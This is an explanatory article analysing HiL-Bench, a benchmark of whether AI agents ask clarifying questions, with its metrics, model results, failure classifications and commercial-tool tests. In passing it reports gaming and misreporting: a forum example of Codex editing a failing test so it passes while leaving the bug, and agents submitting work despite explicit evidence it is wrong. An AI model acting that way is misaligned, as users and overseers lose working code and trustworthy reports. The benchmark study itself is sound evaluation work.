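Scale also has ties to companies whose models compete on benchmarks like this one. Verdict reported that Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025 and that Google, then Scale's largest client, planned to leave as a result. These interests don't make the measurements wrong. Scale released the harness and the 200 public tasks, so other groups can repeat much of the work.

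### A program in place of the person

Every model runs in SWE-agent, a harness for software work, with the same tools and step limit. For SQL tasks, Trinh and colleagues added tools for inspecting the database, searching the business notes and running queries. The agent is told that it can reach a knowledgeable human collaborator through a tool named ask_human, and that it should use the tool for information it can't get from its surroundings, so if it never asks, the reason can't be that it didn't know it could.

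The collaborator is a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Scale keeps fixed so that it is the same for every agent. The annotators wrote a registry that contains, for each blocker, a description of the gap, the exact answer, and sample questions that should produce that answer. When the agent asks a question, Llama compares it with these descriptions and samples. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the recorded answer. Otherwise it returns only "irrelevant question".

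The tool rejects questions that cover a general topic without isolating the gap. In the pit-stop task, an agent that asked for the longest duration that counts as "quick" should receive the threshold, but one that asked for more details about the request should not. A question that only partly overlaps with a blocker succeeds if a helpful person would naturally give the answer in reply. If a question covers several blockers, the tool answers at most one, whichever the question targets most directly. GPT-5.2 tends to combine questions, so it would miss some answers here.

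Unlike the simulated user in Ambig-SWE, HiL-Bench's tool never provides information the agent didn't ask for. Trinh and colleagues chose this design so that the replies would be reproducible and a free-form conversation couldn't affect the scores. The drawback is that the reply "irrelevant question" is less clear than a person's answer would usually be. It can mean that the agent asked about something unimportant, that it asked too vaguely, or that Llama failed to recognise a good question.

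To measure how often Llama makes mistakes, two people labelled a set of agents' questions as relevant or irrelevant to particular blockers, and a third settled their disagreements. People agreed with 97% of the matches Llama made (its precision), and Llama found 91% of the matches that people found (its recall). Where recall on a task was below 80%, Trinh and colleagues added sample questions until it rose above 85%.

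The paper justifies the tool's higher precision by arguing that rejecting valid questions does more damage than accepting bad ones. That argument implies that recall should be higher, because rejecting valid questions lowers recall, while accepting bad ones lowers precision.

The missed matches matter because the agent needs every answer. If Llama rejects 9% of valid questions at random, an agent that asks one good question about each of four blockers gets all four answers only 69% of the time (0.91⁴). It can reword a rejected question and try again, but the rejection still lowers its precision. It may also conclude from the rejection that the detail doesn't matter, and guess.

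### Gaps that appear during the work

The main design principle, which Trinh and colleagues call progressive discovery, is that many blockers come to light only once the agent has started. A request for the schools with the best "overall" rating seems complete until the agent lists the database columns and finds seven with similar labels. The agent can then ask which one to use, or it can pick one and may build several more steps on that choice before it reaches the next blocker. An agent also fails if it asks all its questions at the start and then stops looking for gaps.

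Claude Opus 4.6's blocker recall fell from 61% to 11% when it couldn't inspect the database or the notes, which is evidence that the blockers are hidden at the start. The fall probably overstates how much is hidden, because blocker recall counts only gaps that the agent both notices and asks about precisely enough to settle. An agent that can't see the seven rating columns might still suspect that "overall" is vague and ask what it means, but whether it gets an answer depends on how closely the question matches the registry. Some of the lost recall may therefore come from vague questions about gaps that the agent did notice. Even so, the agent needed to explore before it could ask well, as the design intends.

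The trial covered only SQL tasks, where blockers can appear in the question, the column descriptions, the test queries or the business notes. In the software tasks, they appear in either the problem statement or the code. A larger share of the software blockers are contradictions, the type for which Claude's recall fell least, so more of the blockers in these tasks may be visible from the start.

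### Scoring the questions

Pass@3 shows whether the finished work is right, but not how the agent went about asking. For that, Trinh and colleagues use two measures and a combination of them:

question precision = questions that target a real blocker ÷ all questions asked

blocker recall = blockers settled by asking ÷ all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks few but relevant questions has high precision and low recall, while one that asks about everything has low precision and high recall. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't make up for very low precision with high recall.

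In the paper's example, a task has five blockers and an agent settles four of them with 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8% (4 of 50). The ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is

2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ (0.08 + 0.80) = 14.5%.

If another agent asks only two questions about the same task and each settles a blocker, its precision is 100%, its recall is 40%, and its Ask-F1 is 57%. That is about four times the first agent's score, although it settled half as many blockers. Both agents would almost certainly fail the task, because the first would still have to guess at one blocker and the second at three.

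If no question repeats an earlier one, the formula reduces to

Ask-F1 = 2 × blockers settled ÷ (questions asked + blockers in the task).

An agent that settles all five blockers scores 100% with five questions, 67% with ten and 18% with fifty. With up to 12 questions, it still outscores the agent that asked two perfect ones. One more question raises the expected score if its chance of settling a new blocker is more than half the current Ask-F1. After two perfect questions, a third is worth asking if it has more than a 29% chance of success. This threshold leaves fairly generous room for uncertain questions, but it doesn't account for how long the user needs to answer or how much harm a wrong guess would do.

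Ask-F1 doesn't penalize repeated questions. As the paper writes the formula, a question counts as relevant if it targets any blocker, including one that the agent has already settled. An agent that asked fifty rewordings of one good question would have 100% precision. If it settled one of five blockers, its Ask-F1 would be 33%, more than double the score of the agent that settled four. *CONTRA* (2026), a paper on clarifying questions in code generation, uses a stricter measure that credits only questions matching a gap the agent hasn't yet covered and counts questions about fully specified tasks as errors. HiL-Bench has no fully specified tasks in its with-tool condition, so it can't show whether an agent would avoid asking questions when nothing is missing.

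Excess questions also lower only Ask-F1. An agent that asks 50 questions, resolves all five blockers and submits a correct solution gets the same pass@3 as one that does so with five questions.

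## HiL-Bench results and how model families fail

In spring 2026, Trinh and colleagues ran four leading models on HiL-Bench. Each solved most tasks when it had all the information at the start, but few when it had to decide what to ask. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 80% of tasks with full information and 24% with a tool for asking questions. Later models score far higher. By 5 December 2026, the top model in Scale's ranking passed about 80% with the tool, roughly matching Opus 4.6's score with full information.

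| Tasks | Model | Full-information pass@3 (%) | With-tool pass@3 (%) | Judgment gap (points) | Blocker recall (%) | Question precision (%) | Ask-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 81 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 69 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 53 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 51 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
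| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 65 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 66 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 79 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 60 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

The paper's text and tables disagree in places. In the text, Trinh and colleagues report best with-tool pass rates of 38% on SQL and 12% on software, and Elfeki and colleagues repeat both figures in the 20 April launch post. The table has 39.3% and 9.4%. The text also gives an average Ask-F1 of 40.5% for SQL and 37.4% for software, but the rows of the table average 39.1% and 35.0%. The figures that follow come from the tables, which are more reliable because their precision and recall agree with a separate count of how many questions each model asked.

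Each half of the benchmark has 150 tasks. On the software half, Claude passed 14, Gemini eight, GPT-5.3-Codex three and GPT-5.4 two, so these pass rates rest on very few successes. On SQL, Claude passed 59 and Gemini 53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drop from the full-information condition is far too large to be due to chance.

Trinh and colleagues describe the judgment gap as comparable in size on software and SQL tasks. That is true in percentage points, but a model that solves fewer tasks with full information has fewer points to lose. GPT-5.3-Codex has a smaller gap on software (65 points) than on SQL (81), yet it kept only 3% of its full-information score on software and 6% on SQL. Claude kept 14% on software and 43% on SQL, and Gemini kept 6% and 40%. By this measure, the software tasks were much harder than the SQL tasks. Even with full information, Claude and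 both GPT models each failed about a third of the software tasks.

In an appendix to the April version of the paper, Trinh and colleagues also report pass rates across all tasks, with the tool available, for two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 (21%) and MiniMax-M2.5 (7%), and one American model, Grok-4.20 (8%).

### Why settling most blockers still fails most tasks

Claude settled 61% of the SQL blockers by asking but passed only 39% of the SQL tasks. Much of that difference is arithmetic, because a run normally succeeds only if the agent settles every blocker. If r is the chance of settling any one of a task's k blockers, the chance of settling them all in one run is about

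r^k.

For Claude on SQL tasks, r is 0.61 and a task has 3.99 blockers on average, so the probability that one run resolves every blocker is 0.61^3.99, or about 0.14. The probability that at least one of three runs does so is 1 − (1 − 0.14)³, or about 0.36. The observed pass rate was 39%. On software tasks, r is 0.35 and a task has 3.55 blockers on average, so the probability is about 0.02 for one run and 0.07 for three. The observed pass rate was 9%.

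This calculation is a rough illustration and does not come from Trinh and colleagues. It assumes that the agent has the same chance of settling every blocker, that the blockers and the three runs are independent, and that the agent neither guesses correctly nor makes any other mistake. None of these assumptions is quite true, and some make the prediction too high while others make it too low. An agent that asks well on some tasks and badly on others will complete more tasks than r^k predicts, because its successes are concentrated in the same tasks. An agent that overlooks the same word in every run gains less from three attempts. Mistakes in the code lower the pass rate, and lucky guesses raise it. The close match for Claude is probably partly a coincidence.

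The same calculation for all four models, with recall rounded to a whole percentage, gives these figures:

| Model | SQL, predicted pass@3 (%) | SQL, observed (%) | Software, predicted pass@3 (%) | Software, observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 35 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 39 | 7 | 9 |

GPT-5.4 on SQL is the exception. It would be expected to pass one or two tasks but passed 26. One possibility is that its questions were spread unevenly across runs. If it settled every blocker in 23% of its runs and none in the others, its recall would be 23% and it could pass at least that share of tasks. Another possibility is that it asked about some of the blockers and guessed the rest correctly. The near-zero pass rates without the tool suggest that an agent is unlikely to guess four answers in a row, but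 guessing the last one or two is much easier. The published averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but a count of tasks in which it settled every blocker would.

The formula also predicts a steep rise in pass@3 on SQL, from 36% at 61% recall to about 80% at 80% recall. An agent that learned to ask about one more blocker in every five would therefore appear to have improved greatly, and Claude's 39% pass rate makes its questions on SQL look worse than they were. Blocker recall is the fairer measure of how well an agent asks, but the other results are poor by that measure too. The GPT models left at least three quarters of the blockers unsettled on SQL and nearly as many on software, and no model settled more than 36% on software.

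### How many questions each model asked

Multiplying blocker recall by the number of blockers in an average task gives the number that each model settled.

| Model | SQL questions per task | SQL blockers settled (of 3.99) | Software questions per task | Software blockers settled (of 3.55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
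| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 1.2 |

Multiplying the number of questions by question precision gives almost the same figures, so the models hardly ever asked twice about a blocker they had already settled, and the loophole in Ask-F1 for repeated questions made no visible difference. (Trinh and colleagues call one of the models GPT-5.4 in the main results and GPT-5.4 Pro in the question counts. The figures fit a single model.)

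The GPT models asked between one and two questions per task on average, while the tasks averaged nearly four blockers. Their questions were good. About 54% of GPT-5.4's SQL questions addressed a blocker, the same share as Claude's, so it was held back by asking too few.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the GPT models rarely detect the gaps. The question counts are consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with a habit of asking once or twice and then continuing with the task. In the study by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every MCP-Atlas run and averaged 1.7 questions in those runs. GPT-5.4 also averaged 1.7 questions per task on HiL-Bench's SQL half. Asking about that many questions made GPT-5.2 look eager to ask on tasks with fewer than four missing details, and makes GPT-5.4 look reluctant on tasks with four. The models, tasks and instructions all differ, so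 the comparison is only suggestive.

Gemini asked the most SQL questions of the four, and about 4.2 of its 6.6 questions per task got the reply "irrelevant question". It still settled 59% of the SQL blockers, compared with Claude's 61%, and their pass rates were close. The SQL results therefore don't support Elfeki and colleagues' claim that Gemini identifies gaps but asks questions too vague to extract the right information. Gemini needed two more questions per task than Claude, which would have taken more of a real person's time without doing much harm to the finished work. The tool may also have rejected some reasonable questions because it failed to recognise them.

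The two models' order reversed on software tasks. Gemini asked 2.7 questions per task, and nearly half of them addressed a blocker. Claude asked 4.7, and only about a quarter did, so it had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models. Wasted questions don't affect the pass rate, however, and Claude's was the highest.

GLM-5.1's questions were even less targeted. Its SQL precision of 21% and recall of 55% imply at least ten questions per task, and it passed 33% of the SQL tasks, close to Gemini's 35%. Overall, GLM's combined precision and recall imply about seven questions per task, while Gemini averaged between four and five. This contradicts the benchmark's web page, where Trinh and colleagues attribute the two models' similar overall pass rates partly to GLM asking fewer questions. They also say that GLM uses the answers more efficiently, which may be right, since it passed as many tasks while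 settling fewer blockers (42% against 48%).

### Sorting the failed runs

Question counts can't show what an agent was doing when it should have asked. For that, Trinh and colleagues examined more than 3,600 traces of failed runs. A trace is the full record of a run, with the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the failures into three areas: tool use, logic, and "alignment", which here means whether the agent pursued the goal it was given. Within each area it then assigned a type of failure. Four types matter most for the family patterns:

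- Accuracy: the agent acts on something false. It may call the right tool with the wrong column name, or reason from a mistaken belief about the data.
- Completion: the agent never finishes. In SQL tasks, it typically keeps exploring the database until it runs out of steps, without running the decisive query.
- Strategy: the agent takes a wrong approach from the outset. GPT-5.4, asked to find mentorship badges, dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge.
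- Self-assessment: the agent misjudges its own work or, in the alignment area, submits an answer despite explicit evidence that it is wrong.

The classification is less certain than the number of traces suggests. When Claude Sonnet 4 classified the same traces again, its labels matched its earlier ones almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but consistent labels can still be wrong. Trinh and colleagues checked random samples by hand and revised the definitions until they saw no systematic disagreement, but they don't report how often people agreed with the final labels.

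The percentages are also based on small numbers of traces, so a few traces can change them considerably. For the SQL runs with details withheld, the appendix reports 83 to 99 traces for each model and condition, and about two thirds of the failures are in logic. The tool-use percentages are based on 13 to 50 traces each, and the alignment percentages on 15 to 35.

#### GPT: acting on wrong beliefs

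On SQL without the tool, accuracy failures made up 76% of GPT-5.4's logic failures and 88% of GPT-5.3-Codex's, compared with about 42% for Claude and Gemini. These figures are among the best supported in the analysis, each based on nearly 100 traces. With the tool, the two GPT models' shares were similar, at 84% and 79% respectively.

Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models form a wrong belief before they reach a point where they might ask. In one GPT-5.4 run, for example, the business notes stated that a column named economic_resilience did not exist in the live database, but the model decided that "stable economic conditions" referred to this column and wrote its query accordingly. It could have caught this error from the notes, without asking a person.

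The percentages are weaker evidence that GPT models don't notice gaps. An agent might miss that "quick" has no defined threshold, or it might notice and guess 25 seconds. Either way, the query ends up with a wrong number, and the run could count as an accuracy failure. A reader could tell the two cases apart only from the model's written reasoning, and the analysis has no separate category for noticing a gap and guessing.

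#### Claude: recognising that it is stuck

In 45% of its alignment failures, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway, compared with 18% to 20% for the other three models. In the typical SQL case, Claude reasoned that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. In a manual review, Trinh and colleagues found that Claude was the only model to state outright that a task was infeasible.

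The 45% is nine traces out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. Alignment failures were also a small part of Claude's record, and these nine traces are about 6% of the 157 SQL failures the appendix counts for Claude in that condition.

More importantly, the nine traces come from the no-tool condition. Claude had nobody to ask, and the annotators had chosen details that searching would not reveal, so it was right to conclude that it could not do the task. These runs gave it no way to resolve its uncertainty, yet Elfeki and colleagues use the figure to argue that Claude "detects uncertainty but doesn't resolve it". The with-tool condition is the fair test, and the contrast between the models nearly disappears there. Claude's rate was 40% (8 of 20), GPT-5.3-Codex's 35% (12 of 34), Gemini's 31% (11 of 35) and GPT-5.4's 29% (6 of 21).

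Claude also tended to explore without finishing. In the no-tool condition, 33 of its 40 SQL tool-use failures were completion failures, and it used two to five times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as any other model. With the tool, 21 of 30 were completion failures, so Claude still ran out of steps in some runs where it could have asked. A larger step limit might have let it finish some of these runs, so the test's settings may partly explain this pattern.

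#### Gemini: fewer stalls with someone to ask

Without the tool, 56% of Gemini's SQL tool-use failures were completion failures and 38% were accuracy failures. With it, 18% were completion failures and 82% were accuracy failures. Trinh and colleagues interpret this as Gemini moving from stalling to acting, mostly incorrectly. They conclude more generally that the tool changes how models fail rather than how often.

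The counts suggest a more favourable result for Gemini, which had 50 tool-use failures without the tool and 17 with it. Completion failures fell from 28 to 3 and accuracy failures from 19 to 14. Accuracy failures became a larger share only because completion failures had almost vanished. This comparison assumes that Trinh and colleagues analysed about the same number of runs in both conditions, which the similar totals for logic failures suggest. Gemini's SQL pass rate also rose from near zero to 35% with the tool, so it failed less often on these tasks as well as in different ways.

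#### Whether the patterns belong to the families

Trinh and colleagues call these patterns stable fingerprints that training has given each model, and say they persist from SQL to software. The software percentages in the April copy of the paper only partly support this.

| Share of failures on software, no-tool condition (%) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
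| Tool use: completion | 40 | 50 | 33 | 40 |
| Logic: accuracy | 59 | 38 | 43 | 52 |
| Logic: completion | 30 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Alignment: self-assessment | 46 | 100 | 75 | 40 |

GPT-5.4 still had the highest share of logic failures from wrong beliefs, while GPT-5.3-Codex, from the same family, had the lowest. Claude no longer stood out for leaving work unfinished. It had the highest rate of the four models on SQL for submitting work despite evidence that the work was wrong, but the lowest on software tasks. Trinh and colleagues found no software trace in which any model stated that the task was infeasible. GPT-5.3-Codex instead submitted the same failing work several times, even after a prompt to reconsider it.

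In their appendix, Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that the models' failures look more alike on software tasks. They attribute this to software blockers having fewer places to appear. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that the failure pattern depends on the type of task as well as on the model. The pattern also depends on the harness, as Scale Labs later reported a different one for each pairing of harness and model.

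The evidence for family traits is also thin because the analysis covers only one Claude model, one Gemini model and two GPT models. A later GPT model doesn't seem to fit the pattern. Trinh and colleagues report on the benchmark's web page that GPT-5.5 passed 40% of all tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 10%. Each task requires three to five answers, so an agent that asked as little as GPT-5.4 would be unlikely to pass 40% of them. The safest description is that GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 asked little, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked imprecise questions on SQL tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length and sometimes recognised that it could not finish.

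### Why software scored below SQL

All seven models in the April version of the paper passed fewer software tasks than SQL tasks, although the difference for Grok-4.20 was small (7% against 9%). Trinh and colleagues attribute this to what the models already know. Software work relies heavily on general engineering practice, so a model can fill a gap with a common pattern without noticing that it has made a choice. A database request is more likely to depend on an organisation's own rules, such as how many pupils make a school "overcrowded". General knowledge doesn't supply that number, so the agent is more likely to notice that it's missing.

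Claude and Gemini fit this explanation well. Claude's blocker recall was 61% on SQL and 35% on software, and Gemini's was 59% and 36%. Under the r^k formula, these differences alone lower the predicted pass rates from around a third to 7% or 8%, close to the observed rates.

For the GPT models, the lower software score can't come from settling a smaller share of the blockers. GPT-5.3-Codex settled 24% of blockers on software and 14% on SQL, and GPT-5.4 settled 27% on software and 23% on SQL. Yet GPT-5.4's pass rate was 1% on software and 17% on SQL.

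Weaker coding explains some of the drop from SQL to software tasks, but GPT-5.4's score with full information fell by only about a fifth, from 86% to 67%, while its with-tool score fell by more than nine tenths. Lucky guesses on SQL tasks may explain more of the drop. An SQL blocker is often a choice between several columns, so an agent that has resolved the other blockers has a fair chance of guessing correctly. Hidden software tests may require an exact message or behaviour, which is harder to guess. Nobody has tested this, but it would also explain why GPT-5.4 did so much better on SQL than expected from its recall.

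Unfinished work is another likely cause. With the tool available, completion failures made up 49% of GPT-5.4's logic failures on software, 78% of GPT-5.3-Codex's, 64% of Gemini's and 52% of Claude's. On SQL, the highest share was Claude's 24%. The software agents submitted partial implementations and skipped checks. An SQL task ends in a single query, and an answer about a threshold usually changes one line of it. In a large codebase, the same kind of answer may require changes to several files. An agent can therefore ask the right question, get the answer and still run out of steps or stop too soon. These failures add to the judgment gap even though the agent correctly judged that it should ask.

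The number and types of blockers don't help explain the difference. Software tasks have slightly fewer blockers, and more of them are contradictions, which are often visible in the request, so these tasks should, if anything, be easier to pass.

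## The same tasks in commercial coding tools

All the HiL-Bench scores above come from the research harness SWE-agent. Commercial coding tools have their own instructions and ways of asking questions. In May 2026, Scale Labs released HiL-Dynamics, a program for analysing how agents explore, ask and fail, and applied it to HiL-Bench runs in four coding tools: Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the open-source OpenCode with GLM-5.1. GPT-5.5 passed 7% of the tasks in unmodified Codex, and 53% after the researchers changed its instructions and gave it another way to ask.

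Scale Labs mentions five harnesses but names only these four. The fifth may be SWE-agent, since the study also analyses the original SWE-agent runs. Scale Labs doesn't state the number of tasks either. Pass rates of 0.073, 0.533 and 0.120 fit 150 tasks (11, 80 and 18 passes), the size of HiL-Bench's software half, or all 300 tasks, but not the 200 public tasks or the 100 public software tasks. The software half is more likely because the added instructions refer to a codebase. At three runs per task, that would be 450 runs for each version of each tool.

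### Question tools that agents rarely used

Scale Labs first ran each tool with its standard instructions. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity have a built-in way for the agent to question the user. OpenCode doesn't, so the researchers gave it a copy of HiL-Bench's ask_human tool. The agents asked few questions in all four, and Opus 4.7 passed only 3% of the tasks in Claude Code. Pass rates on software tasks were much higher in SWE-agent, where Trinh and colleagues measured 15% for Opus 4.7 and 32% for GPT-5.5.

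One reason is that some tools allow questions during planning but strongly discourage or prevent them during implementation. In Codex, the question tool worked only in Plan Mode, where the agent proposes a plan before changing anything. In the default mode, OpenAI also instructed the model to act first and work from assumptions.

*Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, gives an example in which the user tells Codex to get the tests passing. One test expects an order total of $42, but the code now produces $46.20, and nothing in the files shows which is wrong. According to the user, the agent edits the test and leaves the bug in place. The agent could still raise the matter in an ordinary chat message, but if it discovers the conflict halfway through, it can't use the question tool, which requires Plan Mode, and only the user can switch that on.

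Keeping questions to the planning stage can be reasonable. Anthropic notes in its documentation that Claude's questions are especially common in plan mode, where the agent can read files and run commands before it commits to anything. An agent could find many of HiL-Bench's hidden blockers that way, but it would miss those that become apparent only when it starts writing the code.

How the developer starts the tool can also affect whether a question reaches anyone. According to a reply in *Cursor python sdk use*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, the tool automatically declines the agent's questions when another program runs it locally through its software development kit (SDK). The user who raised the issue had seen the same question tool work in the Cursor editor. Scale Labs ran Claude Code and Codex through their SDKs, so its default scores may differ from what a person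 typing into these tools would get.

OpenCode's agent had a working copy of ask_human and still asked very little, so blocked tools can't explain its results. Scale Labs takes this as a sign that developers haven't fully trained models to ask. But GLM-5.1 asked more freely in SWE-agent, where its precision and recall imply at least three questions per software task. SWE-agent's instructions described the human collaborator and explained when to ask. OpenCode's developers had no reason to include this in their standard instructions, so the instructions probably mattered as well as the model.

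### Two ways of telling an agent to ask

For the second round, the researchers gave every agent a skill file, a document it could consult on when to ask and how to phrase a useful question, and reinforced this guidance in its standing instructions. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity also received ask_human alongside their built-in tools, in case their training or instructions limited their use of the built-in ones. All the agents asked much more often, and these three used ask_human far more effectively than their built-in tools.

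| Model | Software pass@3 in SWE-agent (%) | Commercial tool | Pass@3 as supplied (%) | Best pass@3 after changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | Codex | 7 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | Claude Code | 3 | 15 |

The changes took GPT-5.5 well past its SWE-agent score, but only brought Opus 4.7 back to the level it had already reached there.

Codex's average number of questions per "pass" rose from 0.5 to 4.7. A pass here seems to mean a run rather than a success, since an agent averaging half a question could hardly solve tasks with three or more blockers. The new average exceeds the 3.55 blockers in a typical software task, so some questions must have missed or repeated a blocker. By the r^k calculation, a pass@3 of 53% corresponds to settling about two thirds of the blockers. The calculation works well for GPT-5.5 in SWE-agent, where recall of 55% gives a predicted pass rate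 of 32%, the same rate Trinh and colleagues observed.

Scale Labs tried several versions of the guidance. The original let an agent skip a question if it believed it could find the answer in the codebase. In one revision, Scale Labs removed this permission and told the agent that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough". Claude Code's pass@3 rose by 22%, while Codex's did not improve.

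Another revision kept the ban on inference and added that the agent "MUST ask" and would fail the task if it didn't. With this wording, Codex asked 4.2 more questions per run and its pass rate reached 53%. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per run and its pass rate was 12%, below its best of 15% with a different version. Scale Labs concludes that Codex responds to demands to ask, while Claude Code responds to limits on what it may infer.

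The evidence for Claude Code's half of this contrast is weak. Its best score was only 15%, so its 22% gain must be relative. That is less than three percentage points, or about four tasks out of 150 (from 18 to 22, for example), and a change that small could easily be chance.

Codex's gain is much too large to be due to chance, but its cause is harder to identify. The starting score of 7% appears to belong to the unmodified tool. If so, the rise to 53% combines the effects of the skill file, the new question tool, the ban on inference and the demand to ask. Scale Labs says the ban alone did nothing because Codex was already asking nearly as much as it could. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the roughly ninefold increase in questions under the other wording. Adding the changes one at a time would show how much of the gain came from giving Codex a question tool that worked during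 implementation.

Neither wording is obviously good advice for ordinary work. The ban on inference would require an agent to ask about a naming convention visible in every file, which would annoy a developer. It also conflicts with selective escalation, which means asking only when exploring and reasoning can't settle the matter. The ban does little harm on HiL-Bench because the annotators made sure the codebase didn't contain the answers.

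Requiring the agent to ask has a similar advantage, since every HiL-Bench task has blockers. Codex might ask just as much on tasks with no missing information, as Llama 3.1 70B did in Ambig-SWE. Still, Codex had to find the gaps before it could ask, and the tool rejects vague questions. Its 53% suggests that GPT-5.5 could already identify many of the blockers, and that its instructions or habits had kept it from asking.

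### How much of the score belongs to the tool

GPT-5.5 scored 7%, 32% and 53% on what appear to be the same tasks, with no change to the model. A low HiL-Bench score may therefore reflect the harness and its instructions as much as the model. In the paper, GPT-5.5 passed 29% of all tasks in SWE-agent and Opus 4.7 passed 27%, but the ranking that Trinh and colleagues maintain now lists them at 40% and 42%. The commercial tools' default results would look even worse against these newer scores.

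It is less clear whether the tools or the models caused the different responses to the two wordings, because Scale Labs ran Claude only in Claude Code and GPT only in Codex. Opus 4.7 also asked less effectively in SWE-agent, where it settled 35% of the software blockers and GPT-5.5 settled 55%, which suggests that some of the difference comes from the model. Running both models in both tools would settle this. Either way, Scale Labs found that no single version of the instructions was best everywhere, and that guidance which helped in one tool could lower the score in another.

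The harness also affected when the agents asked. GPT models tended to ask early in SWE-agent, but in Codex GPT-5.5 explored more before asking, even after the instructions changed. *Ask or Assume* found a similar effect. In its ordinary interactive setup, 97.6% of questions came early in the run, according to Vaughan's (2026) summary. When one Claude agent looked for gaps and another wrote the code, 42% came early and 43% in the middle. A single Claude agent told to watch for uncertainty asked 44% of its questions late, when much of the work already depended on its guesses.

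Failed runs ended differently too. GPT-5.5 did far less checking of its work in SWE-agent, while in Codex it often submitted despite visible errors.

Even the best versions scored well below the pass rates expected with full information. Scale Labs puts those rates at 80% to 90%, which would leave a judgment gap of 27 to 37 points for Codex and 65 to 75 for Claude Code. The 80% to 90% estimate may be too high for software tasks, where GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 passed only 67% and 69% in SWE-agent with all the missing information supplied. Measured against those older models' pass rates, the gaps would be about 14 points for Codex and 54 for Claude Code. Blocker recall was the main weakness in all the tools.

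The commercial coding agent Devin has done better than this. By 5 December 2026, running the model SWE-2, it had passed 61.5% of tasks in Trinh and colleagues' ranking. That equals 123 of the 200 public tasks, and it can't be a score on 300 tasks because 61.5% of 300 isn't a whole number. The score is close to those of several recent models in SWE-agent, but it doesn't show how much Devin's harness contributed.

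### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude Code asked real users for clarification, which benchmark runs can't show. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026 and are counted in turns. A turn begins when Claude starts work and ends when it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts it. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic.

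Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for these stops. Claude stopped itself most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped to collect test results or diagnostic information in 21% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to get passwords or other access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. Choices between approaches and vague requests most resemble HiL-Bench's blockers. A missing password differs because the agent can hardly overlook it.

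Anthropic suggests that the rise in questions with task complexity shows some ability to judge uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Features such as plan mode may also affect the figures. Complex tasks probably contain more gaps in information, too. An agent that asked one question about a simple task with one gap and two about a complex task with five would have doubled its questions while settling a smaller share of the gaps.

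The data can't show that share because nobody knows how many gaps the requests contained. When an agent picks a threshold for "quick" without asking, its log contains a normal query and no sign that it should have asked. HiL-Bench can count such omissions only because annotators put the gaps into the tasks and recorded them.

Users' corrections give some indication of how often Claude should have asked for missing information. About 32% of users' interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of its requests for permission to act. Some of these corrections must concern details Claude should have asked about, but others concern mistakes or a change of mind. Users also couldn't correct wrong guesses they never noticed.

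Guessing may be easier to justify in everyday use than on the benchmark. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a user who was watching could often correct a wrong assumption in the next message. The loss from a wrong guess, L in the earlier rule, is then small, but it is much larger in the longest turns, which ran for over 45 minutes.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval of most actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", unless the user's prompt or a skill file explicitly relies on them. The usage figures predate this change, so they may overstate how often Claude Code asks now.

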